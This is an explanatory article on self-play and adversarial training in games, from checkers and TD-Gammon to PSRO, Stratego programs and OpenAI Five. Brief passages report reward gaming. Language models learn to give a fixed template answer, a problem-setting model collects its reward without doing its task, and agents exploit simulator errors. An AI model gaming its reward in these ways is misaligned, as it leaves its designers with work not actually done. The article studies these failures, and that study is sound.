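# Self-play and adversarial training when the only objective is to win

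## What self-play is, and what rewarding only the win leaves out

Self-play trains an artificial agent to play a game by having it compete against copies or earlier versions of itself. The agent often starts with random moves and improves by learning which choices led to wins. Researchers have used the method since the 1950s, first for board games, later for poker and video games, and recently for language models. A related method, adversarial training, trains the agent against an opponent that has learned specifically to beat it.

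In many of these projects, the reward depends only on who won. This objective is easy to state, and it is usually clear who won. It also leaves the agent free to win in any way the game permits, and much of what makes self-play interesting is the ways agents have found to win.

### The self-play loop

Self-play belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards instead of worked examples. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as maximizing the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the sum of all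 rewards, in which later rewards count for less if the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, is below 1.

With a win-only objective almost all of those rewards are zero. The loop runs as follows:

1. The current policy plays a complete game and chooses the moves for both sides.
2. At the end each side receives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.
3. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that the winner's moves become more likely in similar positions and the loser's moves less likely.
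4. The adjusted policy takes both seats, and the next game begins.

Step 3 hides the difficult part. A game may last a hundred moves, and the single number at the end does not reveal which of them decided it. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes one solution, which his backgammon program TD-Gammon used. The network estimates the likely outcome of every position it meets. After each move the program compares the new estimate, Y(t+1), with the one before it, Y(t), and changes the weights w by

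w(t+1) − w(t) = α · [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] · Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t.

Here α is a small constant that sets the speed of learning, ∇Y(k) is the direction to move the weights to raise the estimate at move k, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back a correction reaches. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y(t+1). Only this last comparison uses information from outside the network. Over many games, estimates for late positions come to match the results, and estimates for earlier positions come to match those for later ones.

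Versions of self-play differ mainly in how they choose the opponent. In "vanilla" self-play, the program always plays against its latest policy. In fictitious self-play, it plays against a policy drawn at random from all its earlier ones.

Self-play is useful because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. A novice that plays only masters loses every game, so its better and worse moves all earn the same −1. Against an equal opponent, small improvements show up in the results. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) calls this a curriculum, a sequence of problems ordered from easy to hard, and credits it with cutting the training time of DeepMind's Go programs from weeks or months to days.

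Self-play also doesn't need human examples, which are laborious to collect and sometimes wrong. For thirty years backgammon experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", a bold move that exposes a piece in the hope of building a strong position. A program trained to imitate them would presumably have done the same, but TD-Gammon, which learned through self-play, rated a less risky move higher. A few leading players won tournaments with that move, and by Tesauro's account slotting then virtually disappeared from tournament play.

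### From checkers to language models

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play better checkers than the person who had programmed it. A single learner playing both sides had given poor results, so Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula for scoring positions after every move, while Beta kept one formula for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's formula. If Beta won, Alpha received a black mark, and after three marks the program drastically changed Alpha's formula to get it unstuck. Alpha won 16 of the first 28 games and lost 12, and its learning was erratic. A lucky win could pass a bad formula to Beta, so Samuel began to require a majority of wins. After this and several other fixes, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost four and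 drew six.

TD-Gammon started from random weights, and its first games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, where human players need 50 or 60. After 200,000 games, a network that received only the raw position played as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used hand-made descriptions of the board. The famous results came after Tesauro gave the self-taught network those descriptions too, so the strongest version relied partly on human knowledge, though not on human games. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

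Neither TD-Gammon nor Samuel's program learned only from whether it won. In backgammon, a player who wins before the opponent has taken any pieces off the board scores a "gammon", worth double, and TD-Gammon's signal at the end of each game distinguished gammons from ordinary wins. An MIT lecture page, *TD-Gammon*, simplifies this to +100 for a win and −100 for a loss. Samuel's program had a fixed term for the advantage in pieces. Alpha made its move-by-move corrections by comparing its own scores, and the result of the game decided only which formula was kept.

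In 2016 AlphaGo, which had trained on human games as well as by self-play, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games. More recently, self-play has spread to language models. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) cites Language Self-Play, a 2025 proposal by Kuba and colleagues in which one model alternately sets tasks and solves them. Most such work is limited to programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer. In other areas there may be no clear rule for winning, and somebody has to decide what counts as a win.

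### Measuring strength, and training against a fixed opponent

A policy that plays a copy of itself scores zero on average, no matter how well it plays. Its self-play results therefore cannot show how strong it is, so researchers use terms from game theory to describe its strength.

A game is zero-sum if one side's gain is the other side's loss, as in chess when a win scores +1 and a loss −1. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent. For example, paper is the best response to someone who always plays rock. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time. Exploitability is the amount a best-responding opponent can win on average against a fixed strategy. Someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each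 has an exploitability of ¼ per game, because constant paper wins half of the games and loses a quarter. The equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

Nobody can compute the exact best response to a policy in a game as large as Go, but researchers can freeze the policy, train a second agent only to beat it, and count that agent's wins. This second agent is called an adversary, and its training differs from self-play because its opponent stays fixed. In self-play, the opponent changes whenever the learner does, so a move that worked earlier may later fail. For the adversary, the frozen policy is part of the environment, so it can keep probing the same weakness until it has a reliable way to win.

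An adversary that wins proves that the frozen policy has a weakness, but it need not be a good player and may lose to opponents that the frozen policy beats easily. An adversary that fails is only weak evidence that the policy has no weakness, since a longer search might have found one. The adversary's winnings are therefore only a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. To fix a weakness, researchers can train the original policy against the adversary, which is adversarial training proper. If they then train a new adversary against the repaired policy and keep alternating, both sides are learning again and the procedure comes close to self-play. A fixed opponent can also be used simply for practice. Tesauro mentions a chess learner by Sebastian Thrun that trained against the public program GNU Chess. Once a learner has mastered its only opponent, however, nothing in the training pushes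 it to improve further.

### Cycling, strategy collapse and training collapse

Self-play fails in several ways, and the literature often uses the word "collapse" for more than one of them.

Strategy cycling means that training returns an agent to earlier strategies without making it stronger overall. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so beating the previous version is real progress. In a cyclic game, C beats A, so each new version can beat the last without any overall progress. Zhang and colleagues note that vanilla self-play works in transitive games but can cycle in others. Something similar happens with language models that set their own problems. *R-Diverse* (2026) finds that if the training method enforces variety only within the current batch of questions, the model can drift back to the questions of earlier rounds.

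In strategy collapse, the policy narrows to the few strategies that beat the current opponent and can no longer counter others. Tesauro warned that a self-playing program might settle on "some horrible strategy" that works only in the narrow range of positions it produces itself. Backgammon's dice partly protect against this because they regularly put players in positions they would not have chosen. Checkers and Go have no dice, and Tesauro noted that this kind of problem had already appeared in both. He suggested adding artificial randomness, such as random starting positions.

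Training can collapse when the learning signal is missing or false. Two random players in a game without dice may repeat the same moves forever, and a game that never ends yields no result to learn from. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), the signal was false, and models that trained on the consistency of their own answers learned to ignore the question and give one fixed template answer. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work that traces the plateau of long self-play runs to a problem-setting model that had found a way to collect its reward without doing its task. A review, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), reports a study in which language models normally collapse whenever the filtering of training data fails or the reward stops reflecting reality. These findings apply only partly to board games, because the rules supply a true result at the end of every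 game. A language model often has to rely on its own judgment or another model's.

Matches against saved older versions and unfamiliar opponents help distinguish these failures. A cycling policy beats its immediate predecessor but loses to some much older version, whose strategy later returns. After strategy collapse, the policy remains competitive with its current opponent but loses to players unlike those it has trained against. If training itself has collapsed, results stop improving or get worse against all opponents. One failure can cause another, since a narrow policy generates narrow training data.

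### What the win leaves out

In all of these cases, the agent fails to become strong. A win-only objective also causes a separate problem when training succeeds, because it gives the same score to any two games with the same winner, whatever else happened in them.

A reward based only on winning ignores the margin of victory. Suppose one plan wins by a single point nine times in ten, and another wins by thirty points eight times in ten. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, their expected scores are 0.8 and 0.6, so training will favour the plan with the narrow wins. Where the margin matters to people, as with gammons in backgammon, the designer has to include it in the reward.

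Rewarding only the win also ignores how the game is played. Samuel found this in endings of two kings against one, which are nearly always won. Every move his program considered still led to a winning position, so its scoring did not favor the move that actually finished the game. He had to add what he called a sense of direction, a small reduction in the score for each further move, so that the program would finish quickly when ahead and prolong the game when behind. A discount factor below 1 has the same effect in modern systems, so even this common setting departs slightly from rewarding only the win.

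Rewarding only the win also leaves out which methods an agent uses when the rules don't cover them. Samuel chose checkers partly because its rules are definite and known, and he remarked that many economically important problems lack such rules. In a simulated world, an agent can do whatever the software allows, including things its developers never thought of. An agent that wins with the help of an error in the simulated physics gets the same +1 as one that wins without it.

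Finally, rewarding only the win leaves out the effect on anyone outside the game. "Zero-sum" describes only the players' scores. Suppose two sellers compete for one customer, with +1 for the seller who makes the sale and −1 for the other. Their scores add up to zero even if the customer ends up with something useless.

Training an agent only to win tends to remove considerate play that lowers its chance of winning, though the agent is not hostile or unfair by design. Considerate play may well appear if it doesn't affect the chance of winning, and will appear if it helps. The obvious remedy is a shaped reward, which adds terms such as a penalty for collisions or a bonus for progress. The objection to shaping is that every added term contains a human judgement that may be mistaken, and the agent will optimize for it just as it does for winning. Samuel observed that if the sign of the piece-advantage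 term were reversed, his program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. A reward for winning alone avoids this problem because it measures winning directly.

### Rules and norms

People who play games limit one another's conduct through rules and norms. A rule is a stated condition that determines which moves are allowed, who has won or what the penalty is for a breach. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people uphold by reacting to or sanctioning those who violate it. In chess, a rule forbids moving the king into check. No rule requires a player to resign a hopeless position graciously, but other players will criticize someone who lets the clock run down out of spite, and fewer of them may agree to play that person again.

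A habit can be widespread without being a norm. Nearly all backgammon experts slotted, but they did so because they thought it won games, and when the evidence changed they stopped without anyone feeling wronged. A norm can persist even when someone would gain by breaking it, because other people punish those who do.

Rules are easy to enforce in self-play, because the software can refuse an illegal move or the designer can attach a penalty to it. Norms are harder to enforce. Two copies of one policy in a two-player zero-sum game have no audience and no reputation to lose, and in the usual set-up they don't retaliate for earlier games. Disapproval affects what they learn only if it changes who wins. That may happen when there are more players, or opponents who can retaliate, because another player's reaction then affects the result. Otherwise, a designer who wants a norm to hold usually has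 to make it a rule of the game or a term in the reward.

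## Rock-paper-scissors: why self-play can go round in circles

Suppose a program has learned to play rock every time. A copy that trains against it learns to play paper, which wins every game. The third version learns scissors to beat paper, and the fourth goes back to rock, like the first. From the third version on, each one beats the version just before it but loses to the one before that.

The training record doesn't show this, because every new version wins all its games against its predecessor. But every version is as weak as a strategy can be in rock-paper-scissors, with an exploitability of 1 per game.

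Self-play also does not lead the learner to the equilibrium, which is to play each move a third of the time. A program that starts away from the equilibrium learns only to beat its current opponent, and the best response to a player who plays rock too often is to play paper every time rather than an even mixture.

### Answering the average opponent

In 1951 George Brown proposed a method called fictitious play. Each player keeps a count of the opponent's past moves, treats the proportions as the opponent's strategy, and plays the best response to them. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, write the update after k rounds as

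new average = k/(k+1) · old average + 1/(k+1) · best response.

Each new reply therefore shifts the average less than the one before.

Suppose a program answers its own history in this way, starting with rock. If two moves tie for best, it switches to the one it has not just played. It plays rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, and then repeats three rocks, three papers and three scissors for ever. The play never stops cycling, but the proportions of the three moves settle. After 96 moves the program has played rock 31 times, paper 32 times and scissors 33 times, and an opponent facing that mixture could win only about 0.01 per game.

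Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the averages converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of moves. In rock-paper-scissors, they converge to one third for each move.

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that the guarantee fails outside zero-sum games. His counterexample amounts to rock-paper-scissors in which the winner scores 1, the loser scores 0 and a tie gives both players 0. The scores add up to 1 in a decisive round but 0 in a tie, so the game is not zero-sum, and both players would rather avoid ties. From a suitable start, fictitious play cycles through the six decisive outcomes, staying at each one longer than at the last. The stays grow in proportion to the number of rounds already played, so the averages never settle either. If a tie gave each player half a point, the total would always be 1 and Robinson's theorem would apply.

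Fictitious play is awkward to use with neural networks because averaging two networks' weights does not generally average their behaviour. Researchers either train a second network to imitate the average behaviour or use fictitious self-play, which keeps the old copies. Karthikeyan and Pant use the method in simulated racing, where an agent chooses from a continuous range of actions and computing an exact best response is impractical. They approximate the best response with reinforcement learning and report policies that hold up better against unfamiliar opponents than those of standard methods.

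### The same rotation in gradient learning

A real learner adjusts its weights a little at a time, in the direction that raises its score, rather than jumping from all rock to all paper. The simplest test of whether these small steps settle at the equilibrium is a game with the score f = xy, where one player picks x to make f small and the other picks y to make f large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0.

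Both players follow the slope of f with step size η:

x ← x − ηy, y ← y + ηx.

With η = 0.1 and a start at (1, 0), the next points are (1, 0.1) and (0.99, 0.2). The pair has begun to circle the equilibrium. To see whether it gets closer, square and add the new coordinates:

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

The cross terms cancel, so the squared distance grows by 1% at every step. After 1,000 steps, the point has made nearly sixteen laps and is about 145 times as far from the equilibrium as when it began. A smaller step slows the spiral but cannot reverse it. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that with infinitely small steps, the point would orbit the equilibrium for ever at its starting distance.

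Mathematicians had known since at least 1983 that this procedure fails on such games, according to *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019). The problem became urgent with generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, in which one network produces fake images and another learns to tell them from real ones. *Global Convergence to the Equilibrium of GANs using Variational Inequalities* (2018) proves that in one part of a very simple network of this kind, simultaneous updates move away from equilibrium at every step, whatever the step size. Taking turns helps a little on the xy game. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) shows that the players then stay within a bounded distance of the equilibrium without reaching it, and the average of their positions converges, much as in fictitious play. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles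 and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) demonstrates cycles in a broader class of games modelled on these networks.

The two players in those games have different roles, whereas in self-play one policy plays against itself. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes a symmetric counterpart called the disc game. Each agent is a point on a disc, and agent (v₁, v₂) scores v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ against agent (w₁, w₂). Three points spaced evenly round the centre reproduce rock-paper-scissors. An agent that follows the slope to improve against a copy of itself rotates as in the update above, but in the opposite direction. It spirals out to the rim and keeps going round.

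With a step size of 0.1, one lap takes about 63 steps. Each version beats the 31 versions before it and loses to the 32 before those. A researcher who tested each version only against the previous 30 would see what looked like steady progress.

### Splitting a game into ratings and cycles

Few games are as purely cyclic as rock-paper-scissors. In chess, a grandmaster beats a beginner whatever their styles, but among three grandmasters, the first may well beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game splits exactly into a transitive part, where one rating per agent accounts for every result, and a cyclic part, where each agent's wins and losses cancel out.

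Take three agents. A beats B in 80% of games, B beats C in 80%, and C beats A in 60%. Subtracting one half from each win rate gives edges of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. An agent's rating is its average edge over the whole population, itself included with an edge of zero:

- A: (0 + 0.3 − 0.1) / 3 = +0.067
- B: (−0.3 + 0 + 0.3) / 3 = 0
- C: (0.1 − 0.3 + 0) / 3 = −0.067

The difference between two ratings is the transitive part of their match-up, and what remains is the cyclic part.

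| Match-up | Win rate | Edge | Difference in ratings | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80% | +0.300 | +0.067 | +0.233 |
| B against C | 80% | +0.300 | +0.067 | +0.233 |
| C against A | 60% | +0.100 | −0.133 | +0.233 |

The remainder is a perfect game of rock-paper-scissors, and here it is much larger than the differences in skill. The general proof also subtracts the difference in ratings from every edge. Each agent's remainders average to zero, so its gains against some opponents equal its losses against others.

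Self-play therefore makes lasting progress only in the transitive part, where beating the previous version means having a higher rating.

The split supports only limited conclusions, partly because its ratings depend on the makeup of the population. If C makes up half the population and A and B a quarter each, B's rating rises to 0.075 and A's falls to 0.025, which puts B first even though it still loses to A four times in five. The scale also matters. Suppose the three agents were perfectly ordered, with odds of 4 to 1 between neighbours and so 16 to 1, or 94%, between A and C. Subtracting one half from those win rates would still leave a small spurious cycle of 0.053, because percentages cannot rise above 100. This cycle vanishes if the edges are logarithms of the odds, which Balduzzi and colleagues offer as an alternative.

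### Training against a population

If no single agent is best, it is unclear whom the next version should learn to beat. Marc Lanctot and colleagues proposed a general answer in 2017 under the name policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. Training keeps every agent it has produced and repeats four steps:

1. Every agent in the population plays every other, which fills in a table of win rates.
2. A solver treats the table as a game in which a move consists of choosing an agent, and computes its Nash equilibrium.
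3. A new agent trains against opponents drawn from that equilibrium.
4. The new agent joins the population.

For A, B and C above, the equilibrium plays A and C with probability 3/7 each and B with probability 1/7. None of the three beats that mixture on average, so a fourth agent that does must have learned something new. If one agent in the population beats all the others, the equilibrium consists of that agent alone and the procedure reduces to ordinary self-play. Other versions of PSRO choose the opponents differently. One draws them evenly from the whole population, which is a form of fictitious play.

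Balduzzi and colleagues added their own version, which they call rectified, where each agent in the equilibrium trains only against the agents it already beats or ties with. The population spreads out because agents build on their strengths. If they trained on their weaknesses instead, rock would train against paper and become more like scissors, paper would become more like rock, and the population would shrink towards the middle.

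They tested these methods on Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide 10 coins among three areas. Whoever puts more coins in an area takes it, and whoever takes more areas wins. The game has many cycles. For example, (5, 5, 0) beats (2, 3, 5), which beats (6, 0, 4), which beats (5, 5, 0). The rectified version did best across a wide range of training amounts. The equilibrium and even-draw versions performed about equally, and self-play came last. The methods ranked in the same order in a second game, in which players place servers to attract customers.

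The comparison put self-play at a disadvantage, however, because it used only the final agent from self-play but whole populations from the other methods. When Balduzzi and colleagues kept all the agents self-play had produced, it slightly outperformed the equilibrium and even-draw versions of PSRO in Blotto. In the game with servers it still came last, but by a smaller margin. Self-play had evidently found many useful strategies while going round in circles, and much of its poor performance came from discarding them.

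Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, found something similar with neural networks that played rock-paper-scissors. Each match lasted ten rounds, the networks remembered the last three, and the player with the higher total score won. The researchers saved 100 versions from each training run and played them all against one another. Plain self-play cycled as expected. Versions beat their immediate predecessors but alternately won and lost against older ones. A learner that drew its opponents evenly from its whole history beat most of its earlier versions. One that drew only from the later half of its history lost to versions outside that window.

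When opponents are drawn evenly from all past versions, the early, nearly random ones come up most often because they stay in the pool longest. Hernandez and colleagues therefore tried giving recent versions more weight, and the cycling returned. PSRO did better than plain self-play but still showed some forgetting, as versions after the 37th lost to versions 20 to 26. Yet when the researchers compared whole populations, plain self-play did at least as well as every alternative. They attribute this to self-play quickly finding all rock, all paper and all scissors, which can be mixed to make almost any strategy in the game. These tables come from single training runs with 30 games per pairing, so small differences mean little.

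PSRO was also sensitive to the threshold that decides when a new agent is good enough to join the population. Random play is already an equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, so a learner that starts out random may never produce an agent that reliably beats random play. With a threshold of 85% over 30 games, no agent ever joined. At 60%, the population grew to 332 and training took more than two days, most of it spent computing equilibria.

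Large video-game projects have nevertheless used pools of past opponents successfully, and in other games a single learner has been enough. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learned an online strategy game without a population, human demonstrations or a shaped reward. When it had enough computing power, it held first place on the public one-against-one ladder over two months. Leading a ladder shows that an agent beats the people who play there, which is weaker than showing that it has low exploitability.

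### Damping the cycle

Training a population of policies takes memory and a great many matches. Regularisation aims to reduce the cycling directly, within a single policy. It adds a penalty to the training objective for straying from a reference policy, such as one that chooses its moves at random. The learner then no longer trains only to win, although the result of each game still depends only on who won.

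The xy game shows why this works. Let each player also feel a pull of strength λ back towards the centre:

x ← x − η(y + λx), y ← y + η(x − λy).

The squared distance now changes by a factor of (1 − ηλ)² + η² per step. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, the factor is 0.970, so the squared distance shrinks by 3% a step and the spiral turns inwards. A pull of λ = 0.02 is too weak at that step size, because the factor is 1.006, but it is strong enough if η is reduced to 0.01.

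The reference in this example sat exactly at the equilibrium, but normally nobody knows where the equilibrium is. If the reference is at a distance of 1 from it and λ is 0.2, learning settles about 0.2 away from the equilibrium, at a compromise between winning and staying close to the reference. To get closer, one can gradually weaken the pull toward the reference, or make the point where learning settled the new reference and start again. Here, repeating the second method reduces the distance from 1 to 0.2, then 0.04, then less than 0.01.

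### Stratego

DeepMind used the second remedy in DeepNash, its program for Stratego. In this board game each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. Hidden pieces can cause the same cycling as in rock-paper-scissors. If players usually hide the flag in a corner, opponents will attack corners, and then the flag is safer elsewhere, so a good player has to vary the hiding place unpredictably.

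According to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), DeepNash learned from scratch and did not look ahead during play. In each round of training, the reward was changed to penalise departures from a reference policy, which was random at the start. Once learning settled at a fixed point, the resulting policy became the reference for the next round. The penalty was added to make learning settle and did not specify how to play Stratego.

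DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on a website in April 2022. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), who developed its successor and so have an interest in the comparison, doubt that this result established expert strength. They point out that most strong players had left the site, and that the opponents did not know they were playing a program whose strategy never changed. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it won. The newer program could not be tested directly against DeepNash because, according to what DeepMind told the researchers, the DeepNash code no longer runs.

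Ataraxos, the newer program, uses the first remedy. Training starts with a strong pull and large steps, then shrinks both together. For moves, the pull is towards choosing a random movable piece and then a random legal move for it. For the opening arrangement, training rewards randomness directly. Sokota and colleagues found that reducing the pull too slowly left the program underdeveloped. Reducing it too fast made training focus too narrowly on winning too early, which caused strategy collapse. The program improved quickly at first but soon lost most of its variety, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

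Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, whom Sokota and colleagues describe as the most decorated Stratego player of all time. It won 15, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses and earned extra money for each win or draw. This makes the result better evidence than casual games would be, though a trained adversary would search for far longer than one person can in 20 games. Training cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

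One of the smaller experiments with Ataraxos bears directly on cycling. Before each move, the program estimates the hidden pieces, plays out its options against a simulated copy of itself and adjusts its policy for that one decision, with a penalty for moving too far from what its network proposes. On the Elo scale, where higher ratings mean stronger play, the network alone scored 2095 and the full search 2218. Without the penalty, the search scored 1733, far worse than the network alone. As in the naive loop, it had found moves that exploited quirks of its own network, which other opponents did not share.

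Human players also noticed that when Ataraxos is losing, it stalls and pesters its opponent, which some of them consider rude, and takes gambles they consider arrogant. In the opening, it accepts draws more readily than people do if it estimates that pressing on would lose it more than it gained. Stalling can be the best way to save a bad position, and neither the result nor the pull towards random moves penalises it. The rules do limit it. Competitive Stratego forbids moving a piece back and forth across the same line too many times in a row and restricts endless chasing, and the site that hosted the match declares a draw after 200 moves without a battle. Sokota and colleagues had to build the restrictions on repetition and chasing into their simulator, which included nothing to represent players' disapproval of rudeness.

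### A moving reference, and a game that did not cycle

The reference could also move continuously instead of jumping now and then. *EMAgnet* (2026) describes training that pulls the policy towards a running average of its own past weights. This average was significantly harder to exploit than the latest policy in several small games, including a biased form of rock-paper-scissors, but not in every game tested. Sokota and colleagues likewise found that averaged versions of Ataraxos played about as well as the current ones or better, and varied less between training runs.

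*GARIP* (Savcı, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compares the kinds of reference. On rock-paper-scissors, plain gradient self-play ended with an exploitability of 1.999. This measure adds up both players' weaknesses, so the maximum is 2. The GARIP method, which uses a running average, reached 0.0003, and DeepNash's method of periodic snapshots reached 0.0012. A fixed reference scored 0.0000, but only because it was the uniform mixture, which is the solution to the game. On a random game with ten moves per player, exploitability was 0.121 with the fixed reference, 0.094 with snapshots and 0.003 with GARIP.

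Those figures use each method's default settings, and Savcı reports that well-tuned snapshots do as well as GARIP. The matrix-game version of GARIP also extrapolates from its last two gradients, a technique that can reach equilibrium in such games without any reference. These results therefore do not isolate the benefit of the running average.

Savcı's stronger claim is that a running average is easier to set up safely. Any reference built from past policies is out of date, and if it falls too far behind, it pulls the current policy back to old, exploitable play. A snapshot replaced every 200 steps is about 100 steps old on average but nearly 200 steps old just before it is replaced, whereas a running average can stay about 100 steps behind throughout. In the Coin Game, a small two-player test environment, the snapshot setting produced exploitable policies in 10 of 40 runs and the matching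 average in none. Across the full range of settings, however, the failure rates were 32% for snapshots and 25% for running averages, too close to tell apart, and Savcı withdrew an earlier claim that GARIP never fails in this way. The tests also left out the schedule that DeepNash used to adjust its regularisation.

The most informative results come from four board games, where Savcı trained an adversary against each finished policy. The table gives the adversary's win rate, so a lower number means the policy is harder to exploit.

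| Game | Plain self-play | Average of past opponents | Fixed reference | Snapshot reference | Running average (GARIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% | 86% | 76% | 44% | 43% |
| Othello | 94% | 86% | 92% | 67% | 55% |
| Animal Shogi | 25% | 58% | 87% | 52% | 43% |
| Hex | 93% | 96% | 96% | 89% | 92% |

Both moving references helped a great deal in Connect Four and Othello. In Hex, on an 11 × 11 board, no method learned to play robustly, so the comparison is not very informative. In Animal Shogi, a miniature relative of chess played on a 3 × 4 board, the order was reversed, and plain self-play was the hardest to exploit. It also won 59% of its direct games against GARIP and 67% against the snapshot method.

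Savcı's explanation is that self-play in Animal Shogi does not cycle, so the pull towards a reference policy had no cycling to damp and only held the policy back from good moves. The adversary's win rate in that game fell steadily during training, from 52% to under 30%, but barely changed in the other three games. This fits the theory, but the flat win rates are weak evidence that the other games do cycle, because a policy that learns slowly or not at all would also produce them. A table of results between saved versions of the policy, like the one Hernandez and colleagues made for rock-paper-scissors, would distinguish cycling from a lack of progress.

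## Dota 2 and StarCraft II: training against a population of opponents

Rock-paper-scissors has few useful strategies, and old opponents are easy to keep. In 2019, OpenAI and DeepMind reported results from video games where one match takes thousands of decisions and nobody can list all the strategies. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II. Both trained partly against their own past versions, and AlphaStar also trained against agents trained to find its weaknesses.

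### OpenAI Five and its past versions

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a "hero" who grows stronger by collecting gold and experience, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. A match lasts about 45 minutes, during which OpenAI Five made roughly 20,000 decisions. It controlled each of its five heroes with a copy of the same neural network, and each copy received information only about the parts of the map near its team's units and buildings.

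*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent whose latest version played itself in 80% of training games and an older version in the other 20%. Playing older versions was meant to prevent strategy collapse.

Every ten training iterations, the system saved a copy of the agent and gave it a quality score q equal to the highest in the pool. The probability pᵢ of drawing opponent i was proportional to e^(qᵢ). An old opponent that won kept its score. One that lost had its score reduced:

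qᵢ ← qᵢ − η / (N · pᵢ),

where N is the number of past opponents and η is 0.01.

Dividing by pᵢ makes up for unequal sampling. An opponent that comes up half as often loses points half as often, but twice as many each time. On average, its score falls at a rate that depends only on how often the current agent beats it. In a pool of two, where the agent always beats one opponent and beats the other in half their games, the gap between their scores grows by an average of 0.0025 per game, so after 1,000 games it is about 2.5. The harder opponent then comes up about 12 times as often as the easier one.

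While the agent was improving quickly, the scores of older versions dropped steeply, so it rarely played them. Later it played many more of its older versions, which Berner and colleagues interpret as a sign of slower progress. They report no training run without older opponents, however, so it is unclear how much playing 20% of games against them helped.

### Rewards beyond the win

OpenAI Five did not learn from the win alone. With a single result after 20,000 decisions, it is very hard to learn which decisions mattered. Team members who knew the game therefore wrote a list of events that players generally consider good or bad, including these:

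| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the match | +5 |
| Destroying a barracks | +6 |
| Destroying a defensive tower | +2.25 to +4.5 |
| Gaining 100 gold | +0.6 |
| Gaining 100 experience points | +0.2 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Dying | −1 |

The designers penalized killing an enemy because a kill also brings so much gold and experience that they wanted to reduce its total value. They also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, which kept the game zero-sum. Heroes earn much more late in a match, so the designers reduced every reward except the one for winning by 40% for each ten minutes played. After half an hour, destroying a barracks was worth about 1.3, while winning was still worth 5. A setting called team spirit controlled how much of each hero's reward came from the team's average instead of its own actions. Low values worked better early in training,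 and the designers later raised the setting until the heroes shared all rewards equally.

In a small experiment that rewarded the agent only for winning, it still learned to play, though much more slowly. It reached 155 on TrueSkill, a rating scale on which a player rated about 8.3 points above an opponent wins 80% of games. A simple hand-written program scored about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions scored 254. The win-only agent played the opening less effectively but learned to coordinate fights later in the match. The run was too short to show how good the agent could have become.

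The shaped reward was an imperfect substitute for winning. While investigating a fault, a team member discovered that the network won about 55% of games against the unmodified version when 128 of its learned parameters were set to zero. The shaped reward hardly changed, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had not produced this improvement.

### Professionals and the public

In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost two of three private games against Team Secret, a professional team, then both of its games at The International, Dota 2's main championship. Between October and the following February, it won all ten of its games against three other professional teams. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. The matches used only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes and left out several items. Hand-written scripts rather than the network decided which items to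 buy.

A few days later, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, partly to find out whether unusual tactics could beat it consistently. Over four days it played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4%. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games between them. Its wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned. Without those games, its record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0%. This is good evidence that it had no easy exploits, though four days of public play is a much less systematic search than training an adversary.

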